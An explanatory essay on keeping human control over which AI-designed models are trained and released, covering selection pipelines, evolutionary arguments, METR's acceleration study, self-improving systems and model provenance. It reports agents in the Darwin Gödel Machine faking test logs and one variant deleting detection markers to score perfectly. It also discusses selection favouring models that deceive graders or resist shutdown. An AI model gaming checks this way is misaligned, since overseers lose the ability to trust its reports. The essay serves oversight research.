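# Lineage controls: keeping human authority over which AI-designed models are trained and used

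## What are lineage controls, and what are they for?

Lineage controls are rules and technical measures meant to keep people in charge of which AI models are trained, kept, used to build later models, and released. For most of the field's history, people did all of the building, so nobody needed a name for this. AI systems now write code and run experiments that go into the next model. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* says this trend could lead to a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and says it has not reached that point. Some developers use the term for any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article published in the Los Angeles Times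 in September 2026. The fully autonomous case is best called "full" recursive self-improvement. Lineage controls matter well before then, as soon as an AI system helps choose which models come next.

### One successor, from proposal to release

Suppose a company uses a model, A, in its own research, and A helps to make a new model, B. B is then a successor, meaning a model that an earlier AI system helped to design, train or select. The pipeline below shows the points where B can be dropped. It is simplified, and real companies run many of these steps at the same time.

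1. Copies of A propose a design for B, for instance a change to the training method or a new mix of data. B is now a candidate, meaning a proposed design or trained model that nobody has yet accepted or rejected. A can drop it by ranking another idea higher. A researcher can decide that the idea is not worth the computing time, and an automated reviewer can reject the code. (Anthropic already has an automated reviewer that reads proposed changes to its code before they merge.)
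2. A tries the idea in a small experiment, on a model cheap enough to train many times over. A script compares the score with a baseline and discards the change if it brings no gain. Quite possibly no person ever looks at the losers.
3. The survivors compete for a full training run. This ties up a large block of expensive chips, so whoever controls the computing budget has to agree, and can refuse.
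4. During the run the training software saves checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy, at one point in training, of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Engineers, or a monitoring program, can abandon the run or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Choosing one checkpoint to continue with drops the others.
5. The chosen checkpoint goes through tests of its abilities, its dangerous skills and its conduct. Fixed test suites, other models acting as graders, and human evaluators can all fail it.
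6. B enters internal deployment: the company uses it for its own work, AI research included. A safety or security lead can withhold permission, if the company's rules give anyone that power.
7. Executives decide on release, perhaps after hearing from outside assessors. Customers can still desert B afterwards, and then the company has less reason to build on it.

A promotion is the decision to move a checkpoint to its next use, such as more training, internal work or release. A gate is a point that a candidate may pass only if it meets stated conditions. The tests in step 5 are a gate only if the company set the pass mark beforehand, not if engineers look over the scores and decide by impression. A human veto is the power of a named person or body to stop a candidate at a gate. B's lineage is the chain of earlier models, data, code and decisions that produced it. It includes A, any text A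 wrote for B's training, the scripts that rejected competing candidates, and the budget approval.

In the example, software rejects many of the candidates in the early steps, where most of them are, but the people with vetoes mostly come in later. Internal deployment also comes before release, so B can start proposing designs for a model C before anyone outside the company has seen B. An authority that reviews only released models doesn't review B until after it has begun to shape its successor.

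### Three kinds of authority

"Keeping humans in control" can mean at least three things in this pipeline: setting the selection criteria (what counts as a better model), approving or refusing individual candidates, and being able to stop the whole process rather than just refuse one candidate and wait for the next. One person might hold all three powers, but they can easily be split between people. An executive who can veto any release but sees only the five checkpoints that a test suite ranked highest has the second power, and whoever wrote the test suite has most of the first.

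Harris (2026) formally models this split in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In the model, AI programs design their own descendants, and people have no say in which descendants a program proposes. People control the "fitness function", the amount of computing resource that each program's descendants receive. That amount could depend on scores on a fixed task or on human judgement of the programs.

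Controlling which AI systems reproduce does not guarantee a good outcome. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) uses separate notation for control and for evaluating the outcome. A set of rules determines how a population of AI systems changes from one state to the next, and a human criterion scores the resulting state. A company might fully control the rules because it owns the chips, but it might never have written down the criterion, or might have replaced it with a benchmark score.

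Of the three powers, the power to stop everything is the one whose holder is hardest to identify. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic said it would slow or temporarily pause development if its global competitors verifiably did the same, which leaves the decision partly with those competitors. It is also unclear what should trigger a stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to write risk guidance with developers and governments, starts by acknowledging that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

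### How unwanted traits can spread through selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) gives the best-known argument for why people could lose control of a process even though they own the computers and sign the approvals. He uses three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals in a population differ (variation), later versions resemble earlier ones (retention, or inheritance), and some variants propagate more than others (differential success). Selection occurs wherever all three hold, among web browsers as well as finches.

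AI development seems to meet the conditions for natural selection easily. Companies make many different models. New models inherit architectures, data and training environments from old ones, even when their weights start from scratch. Developers imitate some designs and abandon others. Any heritable trait that makes a model more likely to be chosen will therefore tend to spread, even if nobody asked for it. Being useful makes a model more likely to be chosen, and so does appearing useful. Hendrycks points out that when people reward a model for answers they believe to be true, they also reward it for agreeing with their mistakes. Models that are troublesome to switch off also have an advantage, because people are more likely to switch off the ones that are easy to switch off.

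The Price equation, a standard result of evolutionary theory, states this exactly. In the form that Harris gives, the average value $\bar z$ of a trait changes from one generation to the next by

$$\bar z(t+1)-\bar z(t)=\mathrm{Cov}_t\!\left(\frac{f}{\langle f\rangle},\,z\right)+\sum_n x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}(t)\,(z'_n-z_n)$$

where $f$ is fitness and $\langle f\rangle$ its average. The first term is the covariance between fitness and the trait: if models with the trait get chosen more often, the trait becomes more common. The second term covers whatever changes between parent and offspring. In it, $x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}$ is the share of type $n$ after selection, $z_n$ that type's trait value, and $z'_n$ the value expected in its offspring.

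Suppose one candidate in ten habitually words its answers in a way that graders like, and that 60% of these candidates pass the tests, against 50% of the rest. After one round, 0.06 / 0.51, or 11.8%, of the candidates that pass have the habit. If successors inherit it perfectly, the second term is zero, the odds of having the habit grow by a fifth each round, and after about twelve generations half of all candidates have it. At two generations a year that takes six years, long enough that someone may well notice, but at one generation every two weeks it takes less than six months. Hendrycks likewise argues that the amount of evolution depends on the number of generations, and that AI generations could become very short.

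He also makes the much stronger claim that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will spread their own information at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. That selected traits spread is close to a theorem, but the claim about selfishness is a forecast, which depends on competition between companies and between states being fierce enough to overwhelm their efforts at safety. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, made the early complaint that Hendrycks had supported this forecast only with words, and asked why nobody had written down a formal model when evolutionary biology has so many.

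Harris has since written one. In it, fitness need not rise without further assumptions, and can even fall towards zero. Long-run success depends on a quantity he calls the lineage exponent, roughly the average fitness of a program's descendants, compounded over the generations. A program of middling fitness with very fit descendants therefore overtakes a fitter program whose descendants do poorly, which is a problem for evaluators who judge one candidate at a time. If fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself, then fitness does converge on the highest reachable level. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception.

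Harris suggests basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement. This would help with speed or accuracy, but it is hard to see what task could test honesty. His model also leaves out communication between AIs and any adjustment of their designs to how people behave. Both omissions probably make the problem look smaller than it is.

### The objection from breeding

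Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They compare AI systems to domestic animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. Many dog breeds are obedient and show little aggression because breeders killed the dogs that bit people or kept them from breeding. AI systems are domesticated in this sense. People decided to develop, approve and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not bring it about by competing with other models in the wild. Market competition doesn't have to reward danger either. Airlines compete hard, and flying became safer because passengers, regulators and liability law made airlines compete on safety.

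Boudry and Friederich concede that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army that breeds AI systems for lethality controls their reproduction completely. They also agree that the danger would be grave if systems began copying themselves without supervision, or "going feral". Boudry's later Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), emphasizes the selection pressures and who controls reproduction.

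Hendrycks had anticipated this objection in an appendix, arguing that people mostly select what keeps them competitive, so calling the selection artificial changes little. Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument, at least about prediction, because a breeder who wants gentle dogs and can recognise them does get gentle dogs. But the protection then comes from the breeder's criterion, and it lasts only while people control that criterion. If the test that in practice decides which models survive measures something slightly different from what people want, deliberate breeding will still produce models they don't want.

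In *Evolvable AI*, the evolutionary biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry objected that they had overstated how close ecosystem scenarios are. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that breeding can go wrong too, because evaluators of a complex system can judge only its outward behaviour, and such tests are poor at catching rare catastrophic failures. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its summary of the original study, adds that imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes the control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. It also doubts the comparison with livestock, because thousands of years of breeding made animals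 easier to control, whereas AI developers breed for intelligence, which makes deception easier.

Boudry and Friederich reply that a model that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so the argument from deception assumes what it sets out to prove. This reply works against stories about scheming but less well against the habit of pleasing graders in the example above, which requires no motive and can spread if models that have it pass slightly more often than average. Their better reply is that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it. Whether designers would notice depends on how well they can look inside their models and how much time they have between generations.

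*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats the matter as a competition among four inherited types: self-direction, compliance, display and escape. People limit how many offspring an AI instance can have if they judge it to be self-directed. In the paper's simplest setting, the type with the highest growth factor wins, so penalizing self-direction helps compliance only if neither display nor escape benefits more.

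The distinction between breeding and open evolution is also hard to apply in law. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but argue that regulators cannot act on it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model.

### Four families of control

The proposals for keeping the criterion, the approvals and the off-switch under human control fall into four groups. Provenance records are documents or signed logs that show where a model came from and how its makers produced it. Gates hold a candidate back until it meets stated conditions and, in stricter versions, until a named person agrees. Limits on runs and pace cap the size of training runs or impose a waiting period before a new model may help make later ones more capable. Bans on self-replication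 forbid an AI system from making a working copy of itself on other machines without approval.

The ideas predate the current worry about language models. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of robots that reproduce, proposed that robots should "breed" only in a central facility. The staff there could keep count of them, limit how many the facility made per day, test each new robot before letting it out, and shut down reproduction with a kill switch.

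Slow 3-D printers and limited space restrict how fast a factory can make robots. Model development has fewer physical limits, so we need to ask, for each family, what happens when candidates come ten or a hundred times faster. Anthropic already expects this problem in its own code review, where people may be unable to read changes as quickly as Claude writes them. Human review then becomes a bottleneck that a company in a race has an obvious reason to remove.

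## How much of the work of building new AI models do AI systems already do?

Human review becomes a bottleneck only if AI systems produce a large share of the work, and until recently nearly all the figures on this came from the AI companies. In its June report, Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But code is only one part of building a model, and a person may still have decided what each piece was for. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks.

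### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report on the study. The staff held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, internal surveys, and counts of merged code. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

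METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, to compare how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It found that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year now brings roughly the gain on these tests that two years used to bring, but this does not mean the models are twice as capable or twice as useful to a customer.

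The interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 covers statistical noise, but not every choice an analyst could make about the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices moved the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

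METR lists reasons the estimated speedup could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on those tasks might be faster than on others. Anthropic's early growth may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio that divides by it. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates still seemed to be rising at the end of the study, and the index has at times understated growth in real-world impact. The claim that Anthropic sped up seems fairly well supported, and a factor of two is a reasonable central guess for how much.

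### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's heavy use of AI in research, but stresses that the exact share is uncertain. Infobae's account of the estimate puts it at perhaps 80%. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

It is easy to misread the 80%. It is a share of the acceleration, and says nothing direct about the share of the work. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra 1, and progress without it would run at about 1.2. At the low end of METR's range, a rate of 1.3, the same share would make AI's contribution about 0.24. (This treats the causes as if they simply added up, which they probably don't.)

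METR's other main finding, which matters more for control, is that Anthropic's staff said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that AI cannot yet contribute much on its own to the parts of training that matter most, though researchers described "signs of life" that this could change soon. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in its latest view.

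The public has never seen most of the models that assist in this work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October, or roughly one every six weeks. It is not clear how much each helped to make the next. If each counted as a generation, the habit of pleasing graders in the earlier example would spread to half of all candidates in about a year and a half, instead of the six years it takes at two generations a year.

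### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR could say whether redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's findings did depend on it, and METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the full report ran to about 100 pages. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the people who saw it were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about ambiguous data, which METR itself calls less than ideal.

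Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that a precise account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since publishing these details could bring on the race that METR worries about. But it would justify showing the evidence to a trusted body in confidence, as well as keeping it from competitors. McCandlish said that METR's study was separate from Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's. He also promised, "in the coming weeks", Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where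 it stands against its safety policy.

Anthropic's earlier public account gives some reason to want an outside check. Its August risk report acknowledged that AI had sped up work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

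"Less than two" is true of 1.97, but a reader would hardly guess from it how close the number was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. When the uncertainty is wider than the distance to the threshold, the same data can support saying that the models have crossed it or that they haven't, and the company decides which answer to publish.

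### Why staff report much larger gains

People who work with these systems give far higher estimates. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls at Anthropic, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's productivity doesn't mean an equal gain for the company.

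A twelvefold gain and a doubling can both be accurate if the first measures part of a project and the second measures the whole. Suppose a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 0.54, of its former time, so the overall speed-up is only 1.85 times. The one-half figure is hypothetical, but any part of the work that AI does not speed up will limit the overall gain in this way.

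METR had already criticised this sort of evidence in its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that a staff survey gave little information about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. A month earlier, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had examined a more modest claim of a fourfold gain. It proposed a stricter test, which was whether Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having no AI but a technical staff that did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It argued that a gain that large was very unlikely.

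Counting code avoids the problem of self-report but brings another. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of individual researchers. A textbook version of such a model has research output $R$ depend on code $C$ and other work $O$:

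$$R = C^{a}\,O^{1-a}$$

If $a$ is one third and only $C$ rises eightfold, output doubles, because $8^{1/3} = 2$. This assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. AI-written code may well be wordier, or serve experiments that nobody would have bothered with when code took more work to write. Kwa states this assumption, and adds that colleagues at METR disagree with him and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

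### The companies' own measures of automation

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to directly measure the share of the work that AI systems do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic labels this level of automation AL4. Anthropic says its own models did the rating.

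That makes the index hard to interpret. A Claude model rating how much Claude contributed may overstate it, or may miss decisions a researcher made in conversation before the logged work began. Having people rate a sample of tasks without seeing the model's ratings would help show which of these is happening. The index also depends on which tasks are counted. If AI makes it possible to do many small jobs that nobody did before, and leads them, its share rises even though people still lead everything they led before. This may be why the 26% figure is consistent with what METR's interviewees said about assistance, since a quarter of the work need not include any of the most important parts.

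Extrapolations from the index deserve caution for the same reason. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Some other methods give similar results, but the share has risen for only about half a year, from close to zero, and the last parts of a job are often the hardest to automate.

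OpenAI reports a milestone instead of a percentage. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says people still set its research priorities. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, an article by the trade publication Help Net Security (2026), reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI has set March 2028 as the date for its next target, an automated AI researcher.

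Neither measure tests whether the research is good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two case studies. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but those authors rejected both results. Repeating the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

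Two cases can't establish a success rate, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Both models are also older than the ones METR studied. Still, the agents failed at judging whether the work was worth having, and the index and the intern milestone provide little evidence about that skill. If AI systems can build an experiment but can't tell a good result from a poor one, a company that lets them select as well as build is handing over the part of the work they do worse.

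### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some published systems already write and test changes to their own code. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical proposal for a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

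The system that evolves is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the tools, instructions and control code around it. The language model stays fixed. One cycle goes as follows.

1. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at the start contains a single simple one.
2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, giving better odds to agents that score well and to agents that have few offspring.
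3. A language model reads the log of the parent's attempts at benchmark tasks and suggests an improvement, such as a better tool for editing files. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to add it.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks, with a small batch first and more if the child does well.
5. A child that still works and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The system discards the others.

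The choice in step 2 follows a formula. An agent with benchmark score $\alpha_i$ (between 0 and 1) and $n_i$ working children gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and its chance of becoming the parent is its share of the total weight. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. The system therefore keeps going back to mediocre agents that it has not yet explored. This turned out to be useful, because the line that led to the best agent passed through versions that did worse than their parents, and a variant of the system that kept only the latest agent improved less.

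After 80 cycles, the system's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, had risen from 20% to 50%. Its score on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system made these large gains by changing only the harness, which is the code around a model made by people. The process produced no new model, so on the usual definition the system did not build its own successor.

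The researchers also found a case of cheating. The agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they hadn't run, and wrote fake logs of the results. In a separate experiment, the team had the system try to fix this fault, and scored agents with a function that detected false claims by checking the logs for certain markers. One variant got a perfect score by removing the markers, which stopped the function from detecting the fault but didn't fix it. The team had explicitly instructed the system not to do this.

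The archive helped the researchers find out because it stored every version with its parent and the exact change between them, so anyone who looked at this variant could see the deleted lines. By score alone, they would have picked it as the best. This is good evidence for keeping records of descent, but the conditions were easy. The archive was small, the change was in readable code instead of in weights, and the researchers already suspected trouble when they checked.

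Selecting AI agents by their test scores can favour the wrong thing, even when agents earn those scores without cheating. METR's *Notes* summarises a March 2026 study of code changes that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark. The changes passed the automated tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. A process that develops new agents by selecting for scores on such tests will favour any change that passes, including those that maintainers would reject.

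### AlphaEvolve and ASI-Arch

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar loop to algorithms. A person marks which parts of a program the system may change and writes a function that scores the results. Gemini models then propose edits, drawing on a database of earlier programs, and the function scores each new program. AlphaEvolve can work with thousands of samples from a language model, whereas FunSearch, an older DeepMind system of this kind, needed millions.

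Google used some of AlphaEvolve's results in its own AI development. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. A 1% saving is small, but a Gemini model helped to make the training of Gemini models faster, and software chose among the candidates. The criterion for choosing was about as safe as one can be, because speed is easy to measure, a faster multiplication must still give the right answer, and engineers could read the scheduling rule before they used it.

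*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system built to search for new neural network architectures. One language-model agent proposes a design, another writes the code and trains a small model, and a third analyses the result to inform later rounds. The system ran 1,773 experiments, using 20,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. It found 106 designs that the paper calls state of the art within one family, linear attention, which needs less computation than the mechanism most language models use to relate words to each other.

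Each design's score combined its training loss, its benchmark results, and a language model's judgment of its novelty and quality. The score determined which designs shaped later proposals. People wrote the formula, but the language model's judgment made up a third of the score. Most of the search used models of about 20 million parameters, with larger tests at 340 million. Gains at that size often vanish in models thousands of times larger, so the comparison with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was premature.

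| System | What it searches | Candidates tried | What people fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code around a fixed language model | 80 cycles in a run | The benchmarks and the rule for choosing parents |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, inside code that a user marks | Thousands can be enough | An evaluation function for each problem |
| ASI-Arch | Neural network architectures of one family | 1,773 experiments | A formula that includes a language model's verdict |

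### The selection decisions people still make

None of the percentages above measures how much of the selection AI does. People may still choose every experiment at a company where AI writes nearly all the code, and a script may pick the winners even when people write the code. The evidence on who makes these choices is thinner and differs by stage.

People still choose the goals. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, and in all three published systems the researchers wrote the test or formula before the search began. ASI-Arch is a partial exception, because a model's judgement of each design determined a third of the score. METR's findings suggest that people at Anthropic also still direct the most important parts of training, with AI as an assistant. The companies themselves decide whether to start a large training run, use a finished model internally or release it, but there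 is no public information on how much of the supporting analysis AI now writes.

Software makes most of the choices among small candidates, at least in the published systems. Nobody approved the choice of parent in each cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine, or read each of ASI-Arch's 1,773 experiments before the next began. The people running those searches could inspect any candidate, but they mostly saw the ones with high scores.

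## How can anyone establish which model came from which?

People can refuse a model because of a fault in one of its ancestors only if they know what its ancestors were. The developer can record the ancestors while making the model and declare them. If the records are missing or false, someone can try to infer the ancestors from the model itself.

### Signed records

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A digital signature ties a hash to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

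Suppose a company trains model A, trains A further to get B, and trains B further to get C. It keeps a provenance record for each. The hashes here have four characters, whereas real ones often have 64.

| | Record of A | Record of B | Record of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the checkpoint | 7f3a | c21e | 90bd |
| Hash of the parent's checkpoint | none | 7f3a | c21e |
| Hash of the parent's record | none | 4e6b | d815 |
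| Data | Web text, set 12 | Code written by A, set 3 | Graded answers, set 9 |
| Code version | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Training run | 101 | 188 | 240 |
| Approver | Osei | Lund | Osei |
| Hash of all the entries above | 4e6b | d815 | 52c9 |

The company signs the last entry of each record. Someone who receives C can compute the hash of its weights (90bd), check the signature on C's record, and follow the parent entries back to B and then A.

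If somebody changes the approver of B from Lund to Osei, the hash of B's record is no longer d815, so the signature no longer matches. A forger who has the signing key can sign the new version, but C's record still contains d815, so the forger must also rewrite the records of C and every later descendant. This protection comes from the third row. If C's record contained only the hash of B's checkpoint, it would still match after the change, because B's weights are the same. A company that holds all the keys could still rewrite the whole chain, which is a reason to give an outsider dated copies of the hashes. The company would give up little secrecy, since nobody can work out the weights from a hash.

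None of this shows that a record was true when somebody signed it. A valid signature on B's record proves only that the holder of the key signed those exact entries. Lund may have approved B without reading anything. Set 3 may include text that its description leaves out, and run 188 may not have produced B. The record also has no entry for whichever model suggested B's training method, so an important part of B's lineage could be missing even though every signature is valid.

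Existing standards cover parts of this scheme. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool, which hashes every file in a model and signs the list. This protects against tampering after signing but doesn't show how the model was made. Software engineers record how a file was made in signed statements called build attestations. The best-known standard for these is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). At its higher levels, the build platform must write and sign the attestation, so that a developer can't easily forge it.

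For training, this would mean that the computing cluster, not the researcher, records that run 188 read checkpoint 7f3a and wrote checkpoint c21e. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive was similarly reliable because the software that created each agent also recorded its parent. The cluster could also block any run without a valid parent record. But it can't verify the approver's judgement or what is in the data.

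### Graphs of descent

Records become more useful when they are joined into a graph that shows every model's parents and descendants. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues, 2024) made an early proposal for such a graph, prompted by the case of PLIP, a model that links pathology images to text. PLIP had used 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a huge public collection in which investigators had found child sexual abuse material. PLIP's developers had not rigorously filtered their subset, so the model may have learned from some of that material. Wang and colleagues found at least four widely published models that depended on PLIP. The search took them more than 60 hours, with at least two hours of reading for each downstream model.

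The proposed "unified model record" is a file in a fixed, machine-readable format, with a version number and links to the models and datasets upstream. A central index would hold the records. When someone reported a fault in a model, the index would follow the links downstream and warn the owners of affected models, much as package managers already warn developers about a flawed component. The index had a little over 50 records when the paper came out.

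Public records of models' parentage are still poor. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. The site has a field for naming a model's parent, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. The paper cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of the site's models documented no parent. A company can keep much better records because it can make them compulsory on its own machines. An outsider who wants to check the company's account has to look at the models.

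### Comparing weights

Hashes don't help find an undeclared parent, because any further training changes a model's hash. But further training usually changes the weights only slightly, so a child's weights tend to resemble its parent's. It is hard to decide how much resemblance is enough to show that one model came from the other.

In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how the spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied the claim. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days until someone compared it with the correlations between unrelated models, which are roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The group's analysis later disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it.

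*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get the baseline from the two models themselves. A layer of a neural network contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary because reordering them, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. If two models started training from separate random weights, unit 5 in one is no more related to unit 5 in the other than to unit 900. When developers fine-tune a model, they train it further from its existing weights, so unit 5 in the new model still corresponds to unit 5 in the original.

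The simplest version of the test measures the similarity $\phi$ of the two models, shuffles the units of one model $T$ times, and measures the similarity $\phi_t$ after each shuffle. Ignoring ties, the probability of so high a rank by chance is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{t:\phi_t\ge\phi\}}{T+1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version matches each unit to its most similar counterpart and checks whether the matching preserves the original order. For related models, this gave p-values too small for a standard computer number to hold. It worked even on Llemma, which was trained on 750 billion more tokens (pieces of text) than its ancestor Llama 2, an increase of 37.5%. The researchers also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test correctly treated them as unrelated.

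Anyone who knows about this test can defeat it by shuffling the units of a copied model. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which compares how two parts of the same layer line up across the models. A shuffle that preserves the output has to move both parts together, so they still agree. The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but it worked as intended on 141 unrelated pairs and still identified a copy after the team retrained single layers from scratch.

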